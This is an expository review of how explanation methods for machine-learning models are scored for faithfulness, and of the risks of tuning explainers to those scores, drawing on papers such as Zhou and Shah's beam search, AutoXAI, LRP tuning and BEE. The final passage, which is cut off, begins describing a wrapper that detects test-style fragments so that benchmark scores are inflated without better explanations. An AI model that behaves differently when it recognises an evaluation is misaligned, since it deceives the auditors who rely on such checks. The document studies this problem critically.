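# Risks of Tuning Explanation Methods to Their Own Fidelity Scores

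## How explanations are scored and what gets tuned

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show why a model produces its outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using millions or billions of learned numbers called weights. A person who reads the weights learns almost nothing about why the model rejected a loan application or labeled a photograph of a sheep "cow". An explanation method, or explainer, produces a more readable account of one of the model's outputs or of its internal states, such as a heat map over an image, a few words picked out of a text, or a paragraph of prose.

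Researchers compare explainers by score and revise the ones that score badly, which is how most of machine learning makes progress. With explanations, though, the score can rise without the explanation becoming more accurate, and sometimes a revision only makes it more persuasive. How likely that is depends on what the score measures and what the researchers change to raise it.

### No true account to compare with

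In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) call the evaluation of explanations fundamentally ill-posed, because people want an explanation when they don't know how the model reasons, and so have no correct account of its reasoning to compare the explanation with. One of their examples is a skin-cancer detector that works by picking up the marks surgeons draw on skin. An explainer that exposes this is very valuable. But a doctor who sees a heat map centred on a pen mark cannot tell from the map alone whether the model relies on the mark or the explainer is wrong. A map centred on the lesion is also inconclusive, since a faulty explainer can produce a sensible-looking map of a faulty model.

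So researchers instead measure some consequence they would expect if the explanation were right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that had each proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly address whether the explanation matches the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that existing criteria can disagree about whether the same explanation is faithful, which leaves developers and auditors to choose among conflicting results.

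In this report, faithfulness means how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. A fidelity score is a number used as a proxy for faithfulness, which nobody can observe directly.

### Feature attributions

The most studied kind of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. In a text the parts are usually words. In an image they are pixels or patches, and the attribution, drawn as a heat map over the picture, goes by the name of saliency map. Five explainers of this kind come up again and again:

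- The gradient method measures how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in a feature.
- Integrated gradients adds up those responses along a straight path from a blank input to the actual one.
- LIME feeds the model many altered copies of the input, fits a simple linear formula to the results, and uses the formula's coefficients as the importance numbers.
- SHAP computes the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory: the average change a feature makes when it joins a group of other features.
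- Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how much the output changes.

Each of these methods has its own definition of "important", so they can rank the words of the same sentence differently even when all are implemented correctly. This is partly why people want to score them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Without an answer key, evaluators can ask people whether an explanation makes sense. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that this measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses a thought experiment to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose an explanation is faithful to system A and convinces its users. If A is replaced with a system B that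 reaches its decisions differently, and the explanation stays the same, users will find it just as convincing even though it is false of B.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans should not judge faithfulness, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". They also reject tests based on human-provided labels, because a person who marks the evidence in a text records what a person would rely on. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give an example in *RISE*, where a classifier might recognise a car partly by the road in the photograph. A saliency map that highlights the road would then be correct about the model, but it would score lower on a test that compares the map with a box drawn around the car.

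Helping users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would perform better with the explainer than without it, even though the highlights are chosen at random. The case is artificial, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect. In practice, they worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing explanation that comes with it for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting.

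They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find somewhere it is wrong. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, a question that lends itself to numerical scores.

### Scores that remove features

The best-known fidelity scores all use one idea: if a feature matters to the model, taking it away should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built it into a benchmark of seven text datasets. Write f(x) for the model's confidence in the class it predicted for input x, r for the words the explanation highlights, and x∖r for the text without those words. Then:

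comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the highlighted words are kept, and lower is better. Some papers flip the sign of sufficiency. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) defines it so that higher is better, so readers have to reverse the sign of its sufficiency scores before comparing them with DeYoung and colleagues'.

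An invented film review reads, "A warm, beautifully acted film, if a little long." The model classifies it as positive with confidence 0.90, and an explainer highlights "warm" and "beautifully". Removing those two words lowers the confidence to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Keeping only those two words gives a confidence of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so this explanation scores well on both measures.

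Zhou and Shah combine the two scores by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness. The original confidence of 0.90 cancels out, leaving 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. The combined score thus depends only on how the model handles two fragments, "warm beautifully" and "A acted film, if a little long". No reviewer would write either one, so both are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike the model's training data. Zhou and Shah acknowledge this problem but still delete words because the practice is popular.

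A single cut-off also throws away information about the ranking. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already dealt with this for images. They ranked the regions of a picture by importance, overwrote them one after another with random pixels, most important first, and recorded the classifier's score at each step. The falling line is the deletion curve. If x₀ is the full input and xₗ is the input after the l most important features have gone, with n removals in all, then the average height of the curve is:

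deletion score = [f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)] ÷ (n + 1)

A good explanation makes the curve drop early, so a lower deletion score is better. Comprehensiveness averaged over the same steps is f(x) minus the deletion score. In the film review, suppose removing "warm" lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, and removing "beautifully" as well lowers it to 0.40. The deletion score over those steps is 0.63 and the averaged comprehensiveness is 0.27. If the explainer had ranked "beautifully" first, and removing it alone had lowered the confidence only to 0.85, the averaged comprehensiveness would be 0.18 for the same two words.

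DeYoung and colleagues average the score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, while Petsiuk and colleagues remove every pixel in turn and compute the area under the resulting curve. Petsiuk and colleagues also use the reverse measure, the insertion score, which starts from a degraded image and restores the most important pixels first. This curve should rise early, so a larger area is better.

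All of these scores assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. It is often false. Zhou and Shah mention a review that calls a film great, superb and beautiful. If any one of these adjectives is deleted, the other two are still enough to produce the same verdict, so a perfectly accurate explanation that ranks one of them first gets almost no credit for its first deletion. Averaging over longer deletions reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

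### Sparsity and agreement with people

An explanation that highlights every word of the review has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because keeping every word changes nothing, and its comprehensiveness equals the full drop from the review to an empty page, yet the reader learns nothing from it. Removal scores therefore need to be paired with a measure of sparsity, which is how few features an explanation uses. The simplest measure counts the features above a threshold. Others are the entropy of the importance numbers and their Gini index, a statistic economists use for income inequality, which is high when a few features hold most of the importance. Samek and colleagues used the size of the compressed heat-map file, reasoning that noise compresses badly. On ImageNet pictures, the maps from their preferred method averaged 13 kilobytes as JPEGs, against 22 for gradient maps. When DeYoung and colleagues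 need a single cut-off, they have every explainer highlight as many words as human annotators did on average for that dataset.

Those annotators also supply a score of their own. In ERASER, people marked the passages that support each label, and the benchmark measures the overlap. For explainers that pick whole passages, a highlight counts as a match when the words it shares with a human one make up more than half of the words covered by either. For explainers that give every word a number, the benchmark uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the words people marked sit near the top of the ranking. Going by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction this is a plausibility score, and DeYoung and colleagues present it as one. On film reviews the two sorts of score disagree:

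| Explainer | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All four rows describe the same classifier, so the differences come from the explainers. Attention, which measures a word's importance by the weights the network uses internally to combine words, matches human judgments best but scores worst of the three real methods on comprehensiveness. LIME matches human judgments barely better than random highlighting does, but has the best results on both removal scores. For these film reviews, a team choosing an explainer by human agreement would therefore pick attention, while a team choosing by comprehensiveness would pick LIME. The measures don't always conflict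 this way, since LIME had the best score in every column on two other datasets in the benchmark, FEVER and e-SNLI.

### The tuning loop

A team produces explanations, scores them, revises something, and repeats until the score stops improving or the deadline arrives. The team can make the revisions by hand or use an optimiser. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) even makes the insertion and deletion scores part of a training objective. The result depends most on which of four things the team revises.

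Tuning can change the explanation itself. In the film review, this means trying other highlights, such as "acted" instead of "beautifully", and keeping the pair with the highest comprehensiveness. Zhou and Shah automate this with a beam search, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the insertion and deletion curves directly. The model and the measurement stay fixed, so a higher score at least reflects a different claim about the model.

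A team can revise the explainer's settings. RISE, for example, covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages them, weighting each by the classifier's confidence in what remains visible. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks empirically, using 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another. More masks reduce noise, but other settings involve a trade-off. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a grid search, run on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, over how finely its explainer divides the image. Finer grids gave sharper maps and better deletion scores, while coarser grids gave more spread-out maps and better insertion scores. Both scores are meant to estimate faithfulness, so the best grid depends on which one the team tunes on.

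A team can revise the measurement settings, such as whether to delete a word or replace it with a placeholder, and what colour to paint over a missing pixel. If a placeholder lowered the model's confidence in the film review example to 0.30, where deletion had lowered it to 0.40, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.50 to 0.60 with the same model and the same two highlighted words. Petsiuk and colleagues start their insertion test from a blurred image instead of a plain canvas, and note that this gives higher scores for all methods. They had a good reason, since a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a blank background for a balloon, and they treated rival explainers the same way. Their insertion scores still can't be compared with scores from a plain canvas, and the change didn't improve any of the explanations.

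Finally, tuning can change the weights of a model that writes explanations. Language models can explain their answers in prose, which has no highlighted words to delete, so these explanations need a different score. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes showing an observer a model's answer with and without its explanation, and measuring whether the explanation helps the observer predict what the model will do on a related question. The paper presents this as a test, but a developer could also use the score as a training reward, which would tune millions of parameters. Jacovi and Goldberg considered an older version of this setup, a text generator trained on explanations written by people, and observed that its explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful.

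### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Marilyn Strathern later generalized this to say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Schuff and colleagues apply this to explanations. Suppose someone checks a score against a handful of existing systems and finds that it tracks quality well. If developers then build new systems mainly to raise the score, those systems no longer come from the same population, so the old check gives no assurance about them. Schuff and colleagues say the score's validity can "wear off" in this way, even if the original check was sound for the systems it covered.

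They also looked for the effect on a public leaderboard for question-answering systems that must show their supporting facts. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. Over a sliding twelve-month window, the correlation between the leaderboard's ranking score and the human ratings fell from moderately positive to lower, sometimes negative, values. That fits Goodhart's law, but ten real systems spread over several windows are weak evidence of a trend. The ratings also measure how good the explanations seemed to people, so the decline is little evidence about faithfulness.

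How bad the effect gets should depend on the kind of error in the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises a mathematical result that treats a proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy and considers what happens when only the highest-scoring candidates are kept. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme values of the discrepancy, the top candidates are good and optimising remains worthwhile. As extreme discrepancies become more common, more of the top candidates rank highly because of the error, and further optimisation becomes useless and eventually harmful. For fidelity scores, the goal is faithfulness and the discrepancy is everything else that affects the score, such as a model's odd reactions to sentence fragments. Nobody can observe faithfulness, so nobody can plot the two distributions to see which case applies.

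Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that a score used to produce an explanation may no longer be a reliable check on it. In the extreme case, an explainer can pass a test without any tuning. One common test checks whether the importance numbers add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that explainers designed to have this property pass trivially. Hsia and colleagues even inflate benchmark scores without changing the explanations. Zhou and Shah are aware of the objection to tuning for a score, and respond by asking why, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really do represent the quality of an explanation, anyone builds explainers on other principles instead of searching for the explanation that scores best.

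## Searching for the explanation that scores best

Computing comprehensiveness or sufficiency requires only a model, an input and an explanation. An explainer can therefore compute its own score before it returns an explanation, and keep trying alternatives until the score stops rising. A classifier can't do this with its accuracy, because it doesn't have the correct labels. Zhou and Shah call a score solvable when an explainer can maximise it directly, and they devote most of their paper to examining whether doing so is a bad idea.

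Their definition takes one line. An input x has L words, and an explanation e gives each word a number, so e is a list of L numbers. Write m(x, e) for the score, with the sign flipped where necessary so that higher is better. An explanation e* solves the score m on input x if:

m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible list e

Occlusion, which rates each word's importance by how much the model's confidence drops when that word alone is deleted, already gets the best possible result on two published scores. One measures how often the model's prediction changes when the top-ranked word is deleted. The other, the deletion rank correlation, compares the order of the importance ratings with the order of those same confidence drops, so occlusion's correlation is 1.0.

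Most people would probably blame the scores for this result rather than conclude that occlusion is the most faithful explainer. They would have some reason to, since deleting one word at a time reveals little about a review with three interchangeable adjectives. So Zhou and Shah chose a harder target, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and they describe these two scores as by far the most widely used. They average comprehensiveness over every step of deleting words until the sentence is empty, and sufficiency over every step of adding words until it is complete.

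### The beam search

This target depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the words, so in principle a computer could try every order, but a sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, has about 120 million billion orders. An approximate search is possible because the target is a sum with one term per step. Each term depends only on the words ranked so far, so the search can score the beginning of a ranking without knowing the rest.

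It proceeds as follows:

1. Try every word in first place and compute the first term of the score for each.
2. Keep the best B candidates, where B is the beam size.
3. Extend each survivor with every word it has not yet used, add the next term, and again keep the best B.
4. Repeat until every word has a place, then take the ranking with the highest total.
5. Shift all the numbers by a constant, so that words that count against the prediction come out negative as far as possible.

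The model classifies the invented film review from the previous section as positive with confidence 0.90. This example uses only comprehensiveness, three of the review's words and a beam size of 2. Deleting "warm" lowers the confidence to 0.60, "acted" to 0.80 and "beautifully" to 0.85. The drops are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, so the search keeps "warm" and "acted". Suppose that deleting "warm" and "beautifully" together lowers the confidence to 0.40, "warm" and "acted" to 0.50, and "acted" and "beautifully" to 0.75. The ranking "warm, beautifully" then has a running total of 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, and "warm, acted" has 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. The search discards the two rankings that start with "acted", which have totals of 0.50 and 0.25.

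With a beam size of 100, the search scores about 15,700 partial rankings for a 19-word sentence. Zhou and Shah's search took 4.37 seconds per sentence on one graphics card, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. With a beam size of 1, the search picks the best word at each step and never changes earlier choices. This took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME on the target score, 0.697 to 0.649. Gains were small beyond a beam size of 10.

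### Scores the search did not target

The main experiment used a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the target score and three of the four other scores the paper uses to compare the explainers.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (higher is better) | Verdict changes when top word goes (higher is better) | Share of words removed before verdict changes (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) |
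|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

Beam search scored best on its target, as expected. It also had the best individual scores for comprehensiveness (0.740) and sufficiency (0.020), so the two goals hardly conflicted on these sentences. The other columns test for overfitting to the target, since rankings that merely exploited the comprehensiveness formula should do badly under different formulas. Beam search did not do badly on them. It came first on the share of words removed and finished close behind occlusion and LIME on verdict changes. It lost clearly to LIME on deletion rank correlation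 but was still ahead of SHAP and both gradient methods.

The fourth score, insertion rank correlation, measures how steadily the model's confidence rises as words are added to an empty sentence, from least to most important. Beam search scored 0.423, fourth of the six real explainers, and random ranking beat them all with 0.599. Zhou and Shah attribute this to a flaw in the score. A good ranking puts words that lower the model's confidence in its prediction at the bottom, so they are added first and the confidence should fall before it rises. A random order mixes these words with those that raise confidence, which produces a steadier climb. Zhou and Shah came up with this explanation after seeing the results, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but discarding the score doesn't help beam search against its nearest rival, LIME, which came last on it.

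### Adding noise to the ranking

An explanation can also overfit to the model. Deleting a word from one odd fragment might sharply lower the model's confidence, even though deleting it from almost any other fragment does nothing. Beam search could find that fragment and rank the word far too high. LIME and SHAP are less prone to this because they average a word's effect over many fragments.

Zhou and Shah looked for such flukes by adding random noise to each word's rank, with a standard deviation of up to four places. If a ranking depended on a few lucky fragments, its score should drop sharply once the order changed. Beam search deteriorated slightly faster than the other methods on comprehensiveness and on the share of words removed, but it remained the best even at the highest noise level. Zhou and Shah interpreted this as slight overfitting at most.

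Another check compared the explanations with scores people had given to individual words, from very negative to very positive. Beam search agreed with these scores better than any other explainer except LIME. This agreement is some evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the classifier is accurate and the dataset has no known shortcut, so the model probably relies on words like "dreadful". Without that assumption, the agreement would only measure how plausible the explanations seem to people.

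### Planted evidence

All of those tests measure how the model reacts to deleted words, or what people think of the words. In the paper's most independent check, Zhou and Shah planted the evidence in advance. They gave the reviews random labels, so that the original text predicted nothing, then changed the text to match the new labels and trained a model on the result. The model had to use the changes to predict well. The score, precision, is the share of the planted words that appear among the explanation's top k words, where k is the number of planted words.

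They planted evidence in three ways: adding a single word at the start or end of the review, adding a whole sentence in either place, and making small substitutions throughout, such as changing every "a" or "an" to "the" in reviews labeled positive. Each method had a two-sided version, which changed both positive and negative reviews, and a one-sided version, which changed only the positive ones.

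| Planted evidence | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, two-sided | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| One word, one-sided | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| One sentence, two-sided | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| One sentence, one-sided | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Substitutions, two-sided | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
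| Substitutions, one-sided | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Against LIME, beam search won once, tied three times and lost twice. It won when only positive reviews contained a planted sentence. Deleting that sentence makes the review look negative, so the words that matter to the model are also the words whose deletion changes the score most. With two-sided evidence, negative reviews have their own planted sentence, so deleting "I like this movie" from a positive review doesn't make it look negative. Beam search selects the words that score best, which in this case no longer match the planted ones.

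Even beam search's win is less clear, because the plain gradient method and LIME both did slightly better on the paper's second measure, which is how far down the ranking the last planted word appears.

### How far the result reaches

Zhou and Shah conclude that their findings "largely dispel every concern" about optimising for the score, and they recommend the beam search to practitioners. This conclusion deserves to be taken seriously because the search did well under conditions where Goodhart's law should have the strongest effect. It could choose from an enormous number of rankings, and exploiting any flaw in the formula would have raised its score. It still mostly highlighted words that carry sentiment, rather than commas and prepositions, and it performed about as well as the strongest existing explainer on tests that played no part in the search.

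Beam search raised the target score from LIME's 0.649 to 0.720 but showed no consistent advantage over LIME on the other tests. A team that saw only the target score would conclude that beam search is more faithful than LIME. The other tests support only the weaker claim that choosing beam search over LIME does little harm on data like this.

The result also may not hold more widely. The main comparisons involve one classifier and one dataset of short sentences, and the planted-evidence tests use altered versions of the same dataset. Zhou and Shah give examples of the search on images and tables but don't repeat the tests there. The alternative scores are also similar to the target score, since they all remove words from the sentence and record the classifier's output. One of them, the share of words removed before the prediction changes, even uses the same sequence of deletions as comprehensiveness.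 If removing words distorts the classifier's output, several of these scores could rise together, and their agreement wouldn't reveal the problem. Only the planted-evidence tests largely avoid this problem, and their results were the most mixed.

Zhou and Shah mention that beam search only ranks the words, so a reader can't tell whether the top word matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

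They also run their argument in reverse. Let d be any explainer, and define a new score as minus the distance between an explanation e and the one d would give:

m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖

The explainer d gets a perfect score of 0 on every input, but this isn't evidence in its favour, because the score follows from the definition of d. Similarly, when an explainer is built to maximise comprehensiveness, a high comprehensiveness score shows only that the optimisation worked. The case for its explanations has to rest on the original reasons for trusting comprehensiveness and on independent tests. Zhou and Shah would like those tests to measure practical benefit, such as whether people find more of a model's spurious correlations with the explanation than without it. That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't establish that the explanation is faithful, since Jacovi and Goldberg give an example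 in which random highlights help users.

### Letting software choose the settings

Beam search tailors an explanation to each sentence. Most automated tuning is more constrained, because it adjusts a few settings of an existing explainer and applies them to many inputs. That should make the score harder to exploit, but someone still has to decide what the software maximises.

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, present AutoXAI, a program that recommends an explainer together with its settings. In their example a physician, Bob, wants to know why a model predicted that a patient's diabetes would progress, and a data scientist, Alice, has to choose between LIME and SHAP. AutoXAI uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical guess of how the score depends on the settings and tries the most promising ones next. It maximises a weighted average of three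 rescaled scores:

- Robustness compares how much the explanation changes with how much the input changes, for the worst case near each patient.
- Fidelity comes from a measure called infidelity. The program nudges the input, uses the importance numbers to predict the change in the model's output, and averages the squared error of the prediction.
- Brevity is based on the number of features in the explanation, and fewer is better.

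Alice and Bob give these weights of 1, 2 and 0.5. On a dataset of 442 patients with ten features each, the top places in the published extract went to three versions of LIME:

| Features shown | Robustness | Fidelity | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |

All columns are rescaled so that higher is better. The winner names a single feature and has the worst fidelity score of the three, even though fidelity has the largest weight. It won narrowly. If Alice had weighted brevity at 0.45 instead of 0.5, the three-feature version would have come first. The one-feature version of LIME also won on a second diabetes dataset, where it had the best fidelity score too, so a very short explanation doesn't always sacrifice fidelity.

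Cugny and colleagues print the component scores, and they say that choosing the number of features is subjective and that Bob should look at explanations of different lengths. But the scores in the ranking are the ones AutoXAI optimised, and the table includes no held-out score. Bob can therefore learn which explainer best fits the weights he and Alice chose, but not whether the winning explanation would pass a different test of faithfulness.

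An overall score can also hide which of its parts decided the result. *o-MEGA* (2025) describes a similar selector for the task of matching texts by meaning, which averages faithfulness and plausibility scores. Most of the candidate explainers scored above 0.94 on faithfulness, while their plausibility ranged from 0.35 to 0.68. Occlusion had the highest average, 0.819. Because the faithfulness scores were so close, plausibility almost entirely determined the ranking, and a user who saw only the average might take the ranking as a judgment about faithfulness.

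### Settings inside the network

Some explainers have settings for every layer of a network. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the network's output and passes it backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, until the shares reach the pixels. One version has a setting called γ (gamma) that controls how much positive contributions outweigh negative ones. If neuron j has activation a and feeds neuron k through a connection of weight w, its portion of k's share is proportional to:

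a × (w + γw⁺)

Here w⁺ equals w when w is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose two neurons contribute +3 and −1 to a third. With γ = 0, they receive 150 per cent and −50 per cent of its share. With γ = 1, they receive 120 and −20 per cent, and with γ = 10, about 103 and −3 per cent. Raising γ removes most of the negative regions from the heat map without changing what the network computes.

In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) tuned this setting along with the form of the network. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through. After training, such a layer is a fixed linear step, and engineers can merge it into a neighbouring layer without changing the network's outputs. However, LRP can give a different map after the merge, because it depends on the network's structure.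 Rewriting a network into a standard form in this way is called canonization.

Canonization usually improved the scores, but not always. On the DenseNet-121 network, it raised one LRP variant's fidelity score from 0.26 to 0.33 but worsened its result on a test of whether the map changes with the class being explained. On EfficientNet-B0, another network, it lowered a different variant's fidelity score from 0.29 to 0.20. Canonization did not alter the networks' outputs, so all of these changes came from the explainer.

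Pahde and colleagues divided a network's layers into four groups and tried six values of γ in each, with and without canonization, for a total of 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 combinations. They scored the resulting heat maps for fidelity, sparsity, robustness, dependence on the chosen class, and location, meaning how well the highlighted region matched the object in the picture. High values of γ in the early layers improved fidelity, sparsity and location by removing noise from the maps. But each of these three scores peaked at a different combination, and the three combinations produced visibly different heat maps.

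Unlike AutoXAI, this search keeps the scores separate instead of combining them into one number, so a reader can see that a setting chosen for sparsity may reduce fidelity. But it still isn't a held-out test, which would require choosing the settings on some scores and reporting the result on a score not used to choose them. Pahde and colleagues set out to show that the settings matter, and they leave better search methods to later work.

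*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, which tunes LRP on a batch of 64 images using an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly samples settings and shifts its sampling towards those that score well. Tuning for fidelity produced maps that covered broad regions of the object, and tuning for sparsity produced maps that traced its edges. The paper's fidelity scores are hard to use because it defines the score as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but reports 1.46 for its own method and 2.24 for LIME.

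### A different map for every score

If each score is highest at a different setting, a developer can choose a different setting to maximize each one. *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) does this with integrated gradients and related methods, which need a starting point that represents missing information. A black image is the usual choice, but black pixels in the picture then count as missing, even when they belong to the object. The alternatives include a blurred copy of the picture, random noise, the picture with noise added, and other images from the training set. Researchers have not agreed on which is best. The starting point is part of the explanation method and is separate from whatever the fidelity score uses to replace deleted pixels.

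BEE learns by trial and error which starting points to favour. It picks a type of starting point, makes a map, computes the score of interest, and becomes more likely to choose that type again for similar images if the score was good. It trains separately for each score. For a new image, BEE draws eight starting points, makes a map from each, scores the maps, and returns the one that scored best.

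On the network ResNet-101, BEE had a deletion score (lower is better) of 11.19, compared with 13.18 for the best competing method, and an insertion score (higher is better) of 51.15, compared with 48.14. BEE did better than every other method on all eight scores in the comparison, and optional further training on each test image improved its results again.

Barkan and colleagues trained on 5,000 images that were not in the test set, which prevents one kind of overfitting. But BEE chooses the final map by computing the test score on the test image itself, and the rival explainers' maps were not selected this way. Picking the best of eight maps raises the score even when the differences are pure luck. If the eight scores were independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest would be on average about 1.4 standard deviations above their mean. Part of BEE's lead must come from this selection,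 and the main comparison doesn't show how much.

The eight winning scores also come from more than one set of maps. The picture with added noise most often gave the best map for insertion, in 41 per cent of cases, while uniform random noise most often gave the best map for deletion, in 51 per cent. BEE's insertion and deletion results for the same photograph will therefore often come from different maps. A person who wants to know why the model labelled a photograph a porcupine needs one map, and the main results don't report how a map chosen for insertion does on deletion. Barkan and colleagues openly say that they tune to each score separately, and they defend this by saying that nobody agrees on a single score. That disagreement seems to me a better reason to show the missing comparison than to leave it out.

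### Optimising the importance numbers directly

Developers can also adjust the importance numbers directly instead of tuning an existing explainer's settings. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) does this cautiously, blending the outputs of several explainers in the proportions that give the best robustness or fidelity score. The result can only be a weighted average of existing explanations.

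Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, remove that restriction. They write each desirable property as a loss, a number to make as small as possible, and let the user set the weights. With faithfulness and robustness, the optimiser minimises:

weight₁ × (distance between each explanation and the model's gradient)² + weight₂ × (differences between explanations of similar inputs)²

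with both parts summed over all the inputs. Take the function f(x) = x³ at x = 1 and x = 3, where its slopes are 3 and 27. If only faithfulness counts, the best explanations are 3 and 27, so the plain gradient method is perfect by definition. If both weights are 1 and the pair counts once, the best explanations are 11 and 19. They are more alike, and each is further from the slope it describes.

People want such control because they use explanations for different jobs. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which faithful explanations helped people audit a model, while robust ones helped them reason about what the model would do in other cases. Existing explainers offer only clumsy control over the balance between faithfulness and robustness. On some of the functions the team tested, changing how widely LIME or SmoothGrad (a method that averages gradients over nearby inputs) samples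 around an input made both losses worse. Optimising the two losses directly found the best available trade-offs, as measured by those same losses.

They also tried more than one formula for the same property and reported that the resulting explanations were similar. Raedler, Tadesse and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Optimizing Explanations*, a workshop paper from some of the same researchers. They kept faithfulness constant, changed only the formula for robustness, and optimised the explanations for a set of inputs known in advance. Contrary to their expectations, the explanations differed widely, particularly when the inputs had many features. Some were inconsistent from one input to the next or otherwise undesirable, even though they achieved the requested trade-off.

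Raedler and colleagues trace the problem to formulas that judge the whole set of explanations at once and place no limit on any single one. In an invented example, five patients are arranged so that each differs slightly from the next, and a robustness loss adds up the squared differences between neighbours' explanations. If each explanation differs from the next by 1, the loss is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the first four patients get identical explanations and the fifth differs by 2, the loss is 0 + 0 + 0 + 4, which is also 4. Because gradual change and a sudden jump between two similar patients get the same loss, the optimiser can choose whichever helps with its other objectives. The formula might cause no trouble when used to compare ordinary explainers, because they weren't built to exploit it.

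Raedler and colleagues therefore call for work on formulas that check each input separately. Zhou and Shah's target already scores each review's word ranking separately, so beam search can't make up for a bad explanation of one review with a good explanation of another. That may be part of why their search behaved so well. Separate scoring doesn't protect against flaws within a single review's score, because which ranking scores best still depends on the model's outputs for fragments of that review.

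## How a score can rise without a better explanation

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how confident the model is in its predictions on fragments like "warm beautifully", which its users never submit. A developer could therefore change the model's response to such fragments without changing any prediction that people rely on. This would change the fidelity scores without making the explanations better or worse.

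### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia and colleagues built such a model by putting a second classifier, the case detector, in front of the original model. The case detector sorts each input into one of three kinds: a whole text, the highlighted words alone, or the text with the highlighted words removed. For the last two kinds, it must also guess which class the original model assigned to the whole text, so with two classes there are five cases.

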